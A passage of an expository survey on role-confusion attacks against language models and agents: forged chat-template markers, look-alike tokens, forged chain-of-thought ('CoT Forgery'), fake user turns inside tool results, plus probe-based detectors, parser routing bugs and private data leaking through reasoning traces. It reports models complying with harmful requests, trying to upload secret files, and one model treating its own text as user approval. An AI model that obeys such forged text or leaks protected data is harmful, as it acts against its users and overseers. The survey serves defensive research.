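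Deng and colleagues were at least partly right about Qwen3-8B, where the text of the marker accounts for much of the attack's effect. But they were wrong to generalize from one model.

### What the splitting option misses

Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` option makes the tokenizer treat typed markers as ordinary text. Developers can't switch it on for a whole prompt, because it would also split the chat template's genuine markers. Ding and colleagues say approximately 0% of open models use it, and they note on their slides that serving software would not start with it enabled.

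The option also covers only the tokens that a model's developers have declared special. A tokenizer can contain other added tokens, which it still recognises as single units when the option is on. Developers often declare the markers around tool calls and tool results as non-special added tokens. Qwen3-8B does the same with the markers around private reasoning, so a typed reasoning marker would still reach the model as a single token.

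To measure how common this is, Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. These models used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, covering 255 models, the option left some tool or reasoning markers intact, usually about four. They counted only markers that an outsider could get into the prompt by typing them in a message. The option left no such markers intact in the two gpt-oss models or Llama-3.1.

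An attacker can use the markers that remain. On the four models Zhan and colleagues tested that leave some markers uncovered, a forged tool result built only from those markers had an identity gap of 9 to 20 points. When both attacks kept their special tokens, the forged tool result's success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than the forged system message's. But the uncovered markers are still a risk, because agents read web pages and emails through tool results.

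A better method is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately and skip the search for markers in the untrusted part. It then doesn't matter how the developers declared a marker. Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that does this without any retraining. On three models, it left every token unchanged in 562 harmless tool results. Text that quotes a marker, such as a guide to chat templates, stays readable because the encoder doesn't delete anything. Models completed 69.0% of ordinary tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

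Sending untrusted text straight to the step that merges bytes into tokens works on the markers a programmer would probably test, but it drops leading spaces and some accents, and loses emoji altogether. Another model, Kimi-K2, keeps five of its tool markers in the ordinary vocabulary, where the merging step can produce them even without a search for markers, so the encoder needs an extra rule to exclude those ids. The encoder also relies on the application to identify which parts of the prompt are untrusted.

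This applies to open models on servers that the developer controls. Some hosted services reject text that contains marker strings, and outsiders generally can't see how closed models tokenize their input.

### Ordinary tokens that act like markers

Even if a tokenizer never turns typed text into a special token, the model may still respond to forged markers. The vector swaps on Llama-3.1 showed that an ordinary token can have almost the same effect as a special one if its learned vector is similar enough. Anyone can type an ordinary token, and a filter that looks for known markers would not block it.

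In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had already used this weakness for jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Their attack used special tokens and succeeded 62.0% of the time on average across four open models. Removing every special token from the user's text reduced that to 26.4%. When they replaced the removed tokens with the ordinary tokens that had the closest vectors, the success rate returned to roughly its original level. They needed the model's vectors to choose the replacements, and those are public only for open models.

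Zhan and colleagues tested their own defence in a similar way. They first tried six alternative spellings fixed in advance, then searched more than a hundred candidates for each model and chose the best on a separate set of cases. The table shows attack success on direct harm. The first column is the attacker's best result without the defence, and the other two are the best results with every special token split.

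| Model | No defence | Six fixed spellings | After a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

Splitting the markers is a substantial defence on three of these models when the attacker doesn't adapt, but it lowers the success rate by 2 to 12 points when the attacker searches for substitutes. The most successful substitutes on those three models were ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the special tokens. A filter that blocked them would probably need repeated additions, since attackers could try many others, and some of these tokens also occur in innocent text.

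In a language model, some ordinary tokens can resemble a control token closely enough to work as one. SQL injection has no equivalent problem, because a database doesn't treat a word as a quotation mark just because the two are similar. To deal with these tokens, developers would have to change how the language model represents or learns its markers, and forged messages can succeed even without special tokens.

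## Forged turns and forged reasoning

Even when no special tokens are forged, a model still has to work out whose text it is reading, and it uses other cues besides those tokens, including style. User messages tend to be short requests, tool results tend to be blocks of data, and private reasoning is clipped. In training data, the style nearly always matches the role label, so a model can learn to rely on style and rarely be wrong. Such a model mistakes the role of a text when someone deliberately writes it in the style of a different role.

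Researchers call this kind of imitation "role spoofing" and the model's mistake "role confusion." An attacker can do it by putting text on a web page that an agent will read, without access to the tokenizer, the chat template or the model's weights.

### Role probes

If a model obeys a command hidden in a web page, it may have mistaken the command for one from the user, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. To tell these cases apart, Ye and colleagues examined models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model computes to represent each token in its context. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a token's hidden state which role the model has assigned to that token.

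Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training such a probe because user text has both a user label and a user's writing style, and the probe could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Because the copies had the same words, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden states. The researchers also padded the copies so that a passage's position did not indicate its tag, and they ignored the tags' own hidden states.

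For a token t with hidden state h_t, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought:

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

"Userness" is the same measure for the user role. The researchers took a conversation about gardening in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned and answered twice, and scored it under three sets of tags.

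| Version of the conversation | Reasoning text: score as reasoning | User text: score as user | Answers: score as assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tags | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| No tags | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything tagged as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags or replacing them with the wrong ones made almost no difference. In the third version, the reasoning text scored only 2% as user text, even though the only tags present were user tags. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded just as strongly to untagged text written in the style of reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal signal for its own reasoning, which either the tag or the style can activate.

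One conversation with one model is weak evidence, and the larger test by Ye and colleagues did not cover reasoning. They put the user's messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four open models. The messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text, though the tags lowered the user score on gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%. In a later write-up, they add that gpt-oss-20b separates reasoning from the other roles unusually cleanly, so the result for reasoning text may not carry over fully to other models.

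Position is another cue, at least for the system role. gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, scored only about 5% as system text when it was inserted 100 tokens into a shuffled conversation, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the balance between the two role scores predicted moderately well which instruction the model would follow, with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

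### Reasoning the model did not write

Ye and colleagues call their attack CoT Forgery. A second model writes a passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a forbidden request is allowed, and the attacker sends the passage and the request in one message. The researchers tested the attack on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark for jailbreaks.

Without the forgery, the six OpenAI models tested complied with between 0% and 4% of attacks. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%. The average across the six was about 60%. Three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, complied between 74% and 92% of the time.

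Forged reasoning also worked when it was placed in tool results. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. With the command alone, models tried to send the file 0% to 2% of the time, except gpt-oss-20b, which tried 26% of the time. With forged reasoning beside the command, every model tried between 56% and 70% of the time. These figures include attempts where the upload failed.

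A model has good reason to trust its own reasoning. It works through a problem in private so that its answer can build on the result, and it would gain little from this if it had to re-examine every conclusion. The model should give some scrutiny to a user's claim that a request is allowed, but it gives the same claim much less if it mistakes it for a conclusion it has already reached.

If that is the explanation, the quality of the forged argument shouldn't matter much. Ye and colleagues tested this with forgeries that justified compliance by a plainly irrelevant fact about the user or the time of day. These forgeries worked about as well as ones with plausible justifications, with average success rates of 60% and 63% respectively.

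The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When the researchers had a model reword each forgery in more normal language while keeping the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. They also removed particular features one at a time.

| What the rewording removed | CoTness of the forgery | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
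| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary syntax | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The paper presents these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but 61% is the average over all six models, and gpt-oss-20b was above 80% in the main experiment, so the exact levels are a little doubtful. The ordering is still informative. A single common phrase accounted for 19 points of attack success, and sentence structure accounted for 35.

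On average, the forgeries scored higher as reasoning than the model's real reasoning, 79% against 68%, probably because they exaggerate its style and so contain more of its typical features. Across 626 attempts, with and without the style, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. The probe can calculate this score before the model starts its reply.

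That is strong evidence that style drives the attack, but weaker evidence that role confusion is the reason, because rewording a passage could also change a model's response in ways unrelated to roles. A cleaner test would hold the text fixed and alter the role signal inside the model, as Zhan and colleagues did for markers by swapping vectors. Ye and colleagues did not run such a test, though their probe results are hard to explain if roles play no part.

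In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that most leading closed models can now resist the attack. They think these models have learned to distrust text that reads like reasoning, not to recognise where it came from, and they consider this a safety problem in itself. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery has to distrust both. It then puts effort into checking itself, and its reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do next, which matters to anyone who monitors the reasoning for misbehaviour. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are.

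Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. The same write-up describes a known fault in Claude, which sometimes writes assistant text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as if the user had written it. An agent with that fault could in effect approve its own actions.

### Forged turns in tool results

Attacks on agents more often imitate the user than the model's reasoning. The simplest way is to label the text as the user's. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 frames for one fixed command and placed them in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. Only 24% of the frames explicitly named the user as the source of the command, but these made up all of the top 5% by Userness.

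Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The probe scored only the command, which was the same every time, so this result is better evidence for role confusion than the rewording experiment. Userness also predicted success among frames that declared the same role. In the researchers' regression, each 10-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

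Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify attacks of this kind as structural spoofing. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text, and structural spoofing covers any text that fakes its source. The five techniques they list are imitation delimiters, imitation control tokens, text disguised as structured data, fabricated dialogue and counterfeit tool results. They count forged reasoning as fabricated dialogue. This fits slightly awkwardly because they define the class by structure rather than content, and the forgeries of Ye and colleagues worked largely through style.

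Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of the 4,663 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis collected from published benchmarks. Only 8 of 29 earlier classification schemes had included it as a category. It appeared in 76% of a sample of 4,000 attacks from a public contest, where people could adjust their attacks against a defended email assistant. The contest covered one kind of application, and only about 2% of its distinct submissions succeeded, so the 76% measures how often attackers tried structural spoofing, not how often it worked. Someone who tests an agent only on the usual benchmarks will probably see too little structural spoofing.

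Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged turns add to an attack in *ChatInject*. They placed commands in tool results and compared an ordinary injection with the same text inside an imitation of the target model's chat template. They also wrote persuasive seven-turn conversations in which a fictitious user and assistant lead up to the attacker's request, and tested them with plain labels and with imitation template markers. The table gives attack success on AgentDojo, the benchmark of longer agent tasks.

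| Model | Plain injection | Same text in forged turns | Dialogue with plain labels | Dialogue with forged markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
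| Average | 5.18% | 32.05% | 19.97% | 38.97% |

On gpt-oss-120b, almost all of the effect came from the markers, since the dialogue did little without them. On Qwen3-235B, however, the dialogue with plain labels was already more effective than forged turns alone.

Chang and colleagues reached the models through hosted services and don't report whether those services turned typed markers into special tokens, so some of the increase may come from real special tokens. Their tests with other models' templates largely avoid this problem, because a tokenizer mostly has no special tokens for another company's markers. On gpt-oss-120b, other models' templates succeeded at most 10.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for its own template and 0.3% for plain text. On three closed models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most effective open template raised average success from 7.6% to 23.5%.

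The forged template doesn't have to be exact. When Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of its characters, the attack still did better than plain-text injection on all three models tested, so a filter that removes only exact copies of known markers would miss it. However, when they replaced the letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, the success rate fell to roughly that of plain-text injection. A person would hardly notice that change, but it gives the model quite different tokens. The attack's success depends on how similar the forged template is to the real one in the model's internal representation.

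Most of the simple defences failed. The researchers tried putting delimiters around tool results, warning the model in advance and repeating the user's request afterwards. Forged turns still succeeded more often against these defences than plain injections did with no defence. Separate detection programs reduced attack success, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged something, and the agents then failed many of their ordinary tasks.

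### A forged user and the real one

A model may refuse a forged request because it has noticed the forgery, or because it would refuse that request from anyone. An attack success rate does not distinguish between these reasons. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* by having the real user make the same requests.

The experiment used more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's office-work suite. In the control condition, the user asked for the first task and, after the agent finished it, asked for the attacker's task. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first task, and the tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which a user asked for the attacker's task. The forgery imitated the markers and content of a normal exchange.

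ratio = success rate when injected ÷ success rate when the real user asks

| Model | Ratio | Forged user asks | Real user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

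Four of the six models carried out requests from the forged user nearly as often as requests from the real one. Claude Opus 5 carried out slightly more of the forged requests, but the difference is within the margin of error. The control rates are low partly because many of AgentDojo's attack tasks look malicious no matter who requests them.

Edelman and colleagues made one assumption in the attacker's favor, that the software wouldn't escape any characters the attacker put into the tool result. AgentDojo normally packs tool results in YAML, a structured format that escapes some characters. They repeated the test on two models with YAML and with JSON, another common format. The ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. For Claude Opus 5 it was 83.6% with JSON, but the attack never succeeded with YAML. Escaping helped a lot in that one case and only a little in the others,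 so a developer shouldn't count on the choice of format for protection.

Edelman and colleagues say that markers in tool results reached the models only as ordinary tokens, though outsiders can't easily confirm this for closed models. If they are right, splitting the markers protected these models much less than it protected most of those that Zhan and colleagues tested. This is probably because Edelman and colleagues forged a whole stretch of conversation, with believable content as well as markers, rather than a single message.

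They also built a simpler test with 24 tasks in five settings, such as email, calendars and bank accounts. Any task can serve as the user's or the attacker's, so the model can't tell the two apart by how suspicious they look, although some tasks would do real harm if an outsider requested them. Each task requires the agent to look something up and then take one action. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the attacker's action instead of the user's.

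The attack succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% on Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had resisted about a third of the forgeries in AgentDojo but resisted almost none of these, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more of these than of the AgentDojo forgeries. A good score on one benchmark is evidently weak evidence of how well a model tracks roles in general.

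Some providers reject conversation histories in which the client has written the assistant's turns, but this doesn't help here, because the forged turns are inside a genuine tool result.

### Content cues and structure cues

Ye and colleagues treat style as the main factor. Their claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations, goes too far. If it were literally true, it would be hard to explain why a real special token raised attack success by dozens of points in Zhan and colleagues' tests, or why forged markers had such a large effect on gpt-oss-120b.

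Edelman and colleagues distinguish content cues (the style and meaning of a message) from structure cues (the markers and labels around it). To test them separately, they gave models a prepared conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether those words came from a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so the content was misleading but there were no false markers. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added false markers, so the content gave no clue about the source.

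Every model made both kinds of mistake, but in different proportions. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false markers did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false markers did. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so a model probably doesn't have one fixed way of weighing the cues. A forgery that uses both cues doesn't depend on which one the model relies on more.

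It isn't that the correct rule is too hard to learn. If typed text can never become a special token, the model only has to find the most recent genuine start marker and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this with just two layers. In the first layer, each token records whether the token before it was a start marker. In the second, the model gives every earlier position j a score and reads the role at the position with the highest score:

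score(j) = κ·j + β·(n_j + s_j + η·f_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The term s_j is close to 1 if a real start marker comes just before the token, and f_j is close to 1 if a fake one does. The number κ gives a slight preference to later positions, and β is large enough that this preference can't outweigh the other terms. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fake marker counts.

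When η is 0, a role word after a real marker scores about 2β and every other token scores at most about β, so the model identifies the speaker from the latest real role label, whatever an attacker has typed. When η is 1, a role word after a fake marker also scores about 2β. If it comes after the latest real label, the model identifies the speaker from the attacker's label instead.

In a conversation with no fake markers, f_j is zero everywhere and η drops out of the formula. The safe and unsafe rules then give the same results, so training on clean conversations does not favor the safe one. The same small network can also follow a third rule that ignores markers and relies on content. The table shows how the three rules perform against each kind of forgery. The content rule's results hold only with high probability, because it works from samples of words.

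| Rule | Clean text | Misleading content only | Fake markers only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Read the role after any marker, real or fake | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Read the role after real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The proof shows that a model could learn the correct rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it in training. Designers could also make the task easier by labeling every token with its role inside the model.

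### Training against one kind of cue

Developers already train models to resist prompt injection, and many of the training examples presumably rely on content. Edelman and colleagues studied how such training affects a model's use of markers. They built a toy version of the whole process with a two-layer transformer and an invented language in which users, tools and the assistant used words at different frequencies.

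The model first learned from text that mostly had no markers. A tenth of it had markers typed as ordinary text, much as the web contains some transcripts with speaker labels. The model then learned from clean conversations with real special tokens, and finally from conversations in which a message had the wrong role's content but the assistant still responded correctly.

Before the last stage of training, misleading content worked on the model but fake markers alone did not. The last stage reversed this, though forgeries that combined the two still worked nearly as well as before. Across 64 copies trained from different random starting points, the models' attention had moved, on average, from the words of the messages to the role labels, which is a shift from the first row of the table to the second. Their attention did not distinguish labels after real markers from labels after fake ones.

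They then tried something similar on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, using the question about who sent a message. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers, and tested both on forgeries neither had seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean conversations | 100% correct | 100% | 100% |
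| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked perfectly on new examples of the same kind and hardly at all on the other. The last column is more encouraging than it may look, because the model learned to reject marker formats that were missing from its training. Edelman and colleagues don't report training one copy on both kinds, which would be the obvious next step. They accept that such training might solve the problem in future models, but they expect it to be brittle, since a model could pass every example and still have learned some third shortcut. The test also measured only whether the model could name the sender of a message, and an agent could do that correctly and still act on a forged request.

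### Detecting a mismatch

The software that runs a model can always identify the true role of every message, because it put the message in the model's input. If it could also determine which role the model has assigned to the text, it could flag any mismatch. Edelman and colleagues used this comparison to build a detector that doesn't need to recognise the text as an attack.

They first tried asking the model whether a quoted passage had come from a tool. In 1,000 conversations per condition, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B both misattributed every successful forgery, so their wrong answers revealed the forgeries, and neither raised false alarms on clean text. But asking about every passage takes a lot of computation, and an attacker can include an instruction to answer the question falsely. With that instruction, the method caught none of the forgeries on Gemma and 25% of them on Qwen.

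A role probe avoids both problems, since it reads hidden states the model has already computed and doesn't depend on the model's answers. Edelman and colleagues modified Ye and colleagues' method by training the probe on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, and by filling those conversations with random tokens. The probe learned to tell tool text from user and assistant text without seeing a coherent sentence or an attack. In use, it scores how unlike tool text each token in a tool result seems and takes the highest score, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text.

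On these two models, the detector caught over 99% of forgeries with no false alarms on the test set. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless samples, it flagged all 1,000 forgeries in the earlier comparison, including those that told the model to lie about the source. It also outperformed probes that the researchers had trained directly on injections and, for each model, the best of more than a hundred probes made with the method of Ye and colleagues.

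The test set's roughly 2,150 harmless samples produced no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 700. That rate could still be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day. The harmless samples were also ordinary agent tasks. Chat logs or guides to chat templates might be harder, because they contain text that looks like other people's turns.

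The researchers counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. This is fair because a forgery that never works does no damage, but it means the 99% doesn't apply to every attempt. They used forgeries that were new to the probe, but they don't report a test in which an attacker searched for text to defeat it. When Zhan and colleagues tried such a search against their own defence, it restored most of the attack success that the defence had removed, so this is the test most likely to lower these figures.

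The probe also needs the model's hidden states, so providers can use one on their own models, as can anyone who runs open weights, but customers of a closed model can't. Providers seem willing to use this kind of tool. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic has described using linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

Even a perfect role probe would miss a large class of prompt injections. A model can correctly treat an instruction as part of a web page and still follow it. In that case, there is no mismatch between the text's actual role and the role the model perceives for the probe to detect.

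## How reasoning leaks into what the user sees

Private reasoning can reach users even when nobody forges text, recovers the reasoning from encrypted blocks or coaxes it out of the model. Sometimes a routing error in the software sends text to the wrong place. Even when the software works as intended, the reasoning may contain private facts, which are visible to anyone who sees the reasoning and which the model may repeat in its answer. Programmers can fix routing errors like other bugs once they notice them, but researchers have had much less success preventing leaks of private facts.

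### The output parser

The parser that separates reasoning from answers is a small state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when it reads certain tokens. A parser for Harmony, the gpt-oss format, needs three states:

```
BETWEEN MESSAGES   start marker             -> READING HEADER
READING HEADER     header-closing marker    -> choose a destination, then READING TEXT
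READING TEXT       end or tool-call marker  -> BETWEEN MESSAGES
                   anything else            -> send to the chosen destination
```

The parser needs the channel and the recipient from the header to choose where to send a message. If the message is a tool call, the recipient is the name of the tool.

| Channel | Recipient | Where the text should go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| analysis | None | Private reasoning |
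| commentary | None | The user, as a notice of what the model is about to do |
| final | None | The user, as the answer |
| analysis or commentary | A tool | The tool |

A parser can separate the reasoning from the answer if the model writes every marker and the parser has the right rule for every combination of markers. In one format, a pair of tags encloses the reasoning. Some programs, such as DwarfStar, write the opening tag in the prompt, so it is missing from the model's output. Suppose a user of such a program asks for 2 + 2. The model reasons "two and two make four", writes the closing tag and answers "4". A parser that treats text as the answer until it reads an opening tag will show the user the reasoning.

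A parser that starts in the reasoning state would handle this reply correctly. But if the model left out the closing tag, that parser would treat the "4" as reasoning and the user would get an empty reply. Starting in the reasoning state is still safer for confidentiality, and its failures are easier to notice, because people complain about empty replies but may not recognise a stray line of reasoning.

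### Routing errors in practice

Until February 2026, the serving program vLLM misapplied several of the Harmony rules. *Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API* (thepushkarp, 2026) gives an example in which the model tells the user it will search for the weather in San Francisco and then calls a search tool. In one of vLLM's two developer interfaces, the notice to the user went into the hidden reasoning, or disappeared if the reply was streamed as the model wrote it. In the other, the parser hid the analysis channel and treated everything else as the answer, so the visible reply included the structured data meant for the search tool.

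Both errors occurred because the code checked the channel but not the recipient. The fix, which thepushkarp proposed in January, changed six code paths, and a reviewer suggested merging the duplicated logic for the two interfaces. None of these bugs exposed the analysis channel, and a weather query is harmless, but a tool call in a business application could easily contain a customer's details.

The published chat template for gpt-oss made a similar error in the other direction when it rebuilt the conversation for the model's next turn. A Hugging Face user who compared the template with OpenAI's specification reported on the *gpt-oss-120b* page that it put any text before a tool call into the analysis channel, even a notice the application had already shown. The model would then receive public text labelled as private. The same user reported that the model's published settings omitted the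 tool-call marker from the list of stop tokens, so the model kept writing after its own tool call.

It was not always clear which document was right. A Hugging Face employee said the template followed the output of OpenAI's library rather than the written specification because so much was changing during development. When a second user complained that the template closed earlier replies with the wrong marker, an OpenAI employee replied that the template was correct and OpenAI's guide was wrong.

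The model can also break the format's rules. In the forum thread *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer reported that an agent worked well on questions needing a couple of tool calls, but on questions needing about five or more, it would at some point return a raw tool call with its markers as the final answer, and the run would end. Others reported the same problem. The developer concluded that the model sometimes put calls to the developer's own functions on the analysis channel, where OpenAI expects mainly calls to built-in tools, and that the surrounding software had no rule for this. Another user blamed the model alone. These are user reports rather than tests, but the sample output in the thread does show a call on the analysis channel. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the model wrote an unusual header and the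 software failed to handle it.

The developer's workaround searches the reply for anything that looks like a tool call and turns it into a real one. This got the agent working again, but, as with the Log4j flaw, a reply that only quotes a tool call would now trigger one.

Closed models have routing errors too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that when developers turn thinking off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text. The turn ends normally, but the tool never runs. The stray text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. The model can also put thinking tags or other internal tags in its reply. Anthropic gives no figures for either fault.

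Telling the model not to think makes the stray tags more common. The tags may appear because the model has learned to reason before it acts and, with thinking off, sometimes does so in its visible output. Anthropic mainly advises leaving thinking on and lowering the effort setting. For developers who must keep thinking off, it suggests a general instruction against internal tags, because one that mentions thinking tags by name works less well. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject requests to turn thinking off, according to Anthropic.

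### Private facts in the reasoning

Even a perfect parser would leave private facts in the reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this using profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. They gave an open model a profile and a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and it had to decide whether to share one of the details. Age is relevant to a doctor's appointment but usually not to a dinner reservation.

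The researchers instructed the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail. When the researchers classified 100 of the leaking traces by hand, about three quarters of the labels were for simple recollection. For example, a model asked whether to share the user's age began by writing it down.

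Some reasoning also appeared in the answers. The researchers searched the answers for phrases that typically begin a reasoning trace, such as "Okay,", and found them in 5.55% of answers on average and 26.4% for one model, s1. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned with placeholders as instructed, closed its reasoning and refused to answer, but then started reasoning again in the answer and stated the user's age. The parser could not have caught this because the closing tag was in the right place.

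A model can also leak private facts that it has inferred. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing an expense report for the user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete agreements. None of these reveals much alone, but together they suggest that the user is looking for a new job, and the assistant includes that in the report.

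The researchers built 1,000 such tasks and ran four models on them with reasoning turned on, which gave 4,000 pairs of a trace and an answer.

| Where the sensitive conclusion appeared | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trace and answer | 2,855 | 71.4% |
| Trace only | 440 | 11.0% |
| Answer only | 402 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 303 | 7.6% |

Hiding every reasoning trace from the user would have prevented only the 440 leaks in the second row. The totals are so high partly because the researchers built the tasks so that every tool result the model needed also contained a fragment of the secret. The figures therefore don't indicate how often assistants leak secrets in ordinary use.

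In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested a more familiar arrangement, in which an organisation puts records in the system prompt and tells the model to keep them confidential. The prompt contained three synthetic records and allowed the model to give people only their own data. The logged-in user then asked about someone else. Some of the 630 requests were direct, some asked for a translation or summary of the records, and some offered a wrong value and asked the model to correct it.

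The table shows the share of replies that revealed a protected record when the models reasoned first. It leaves out replies whose reasoning ran past the length limit.

| Model | In the answer | In the reasoning only | In either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
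| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

The middle column can mislead if read alone. Apertus 8B has a low figure there because most of its answers had already revealed the record. The answers from Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B revealed protected records equally rarely, but half of Olmo's full replies, reasoning included, contained one. When asked about the deadline for a form, which had nothing to do with anyone's data, Olmo 3 7B still restated other people's records 32% of the time.

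Otroshi Shahreza counts the reasoning as output because an interface may display it, logs may store it, and some services send it back to the model on the next turn. A routing error could also expose it. A leak that occurs only in the reasoning does little harm if nobody outside the provider sees that reasoning.

### More discreet answers, more revealing traces

With more reasoning, a model can disclose less private data in its answers but include more of it in its trace. Green and colleagues measured both effects by controlling how long three models reasoned. If a model produced the closing tag too early, the software replaced the tag with a phrase such as "But, wait," and the model continued. As reasoning increased from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and the share of traces containing private details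 rose by about 12 points.

The models became more cautious, but their judgement did not clearly improve. Two of the three also shared fewer of the details the task needed, by 8 and 3.5 points, and the third hardly changed. The method may have contributed to this, because repeatedly telling a model to wait prompts it to reconsider what it has just decided. A model that reasons at length without being told to wait might behave differently.

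A little reasoning can also be worse than none. In the same study, all four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B disclosed more than the ordinary model they came from, in one case by 27 points.

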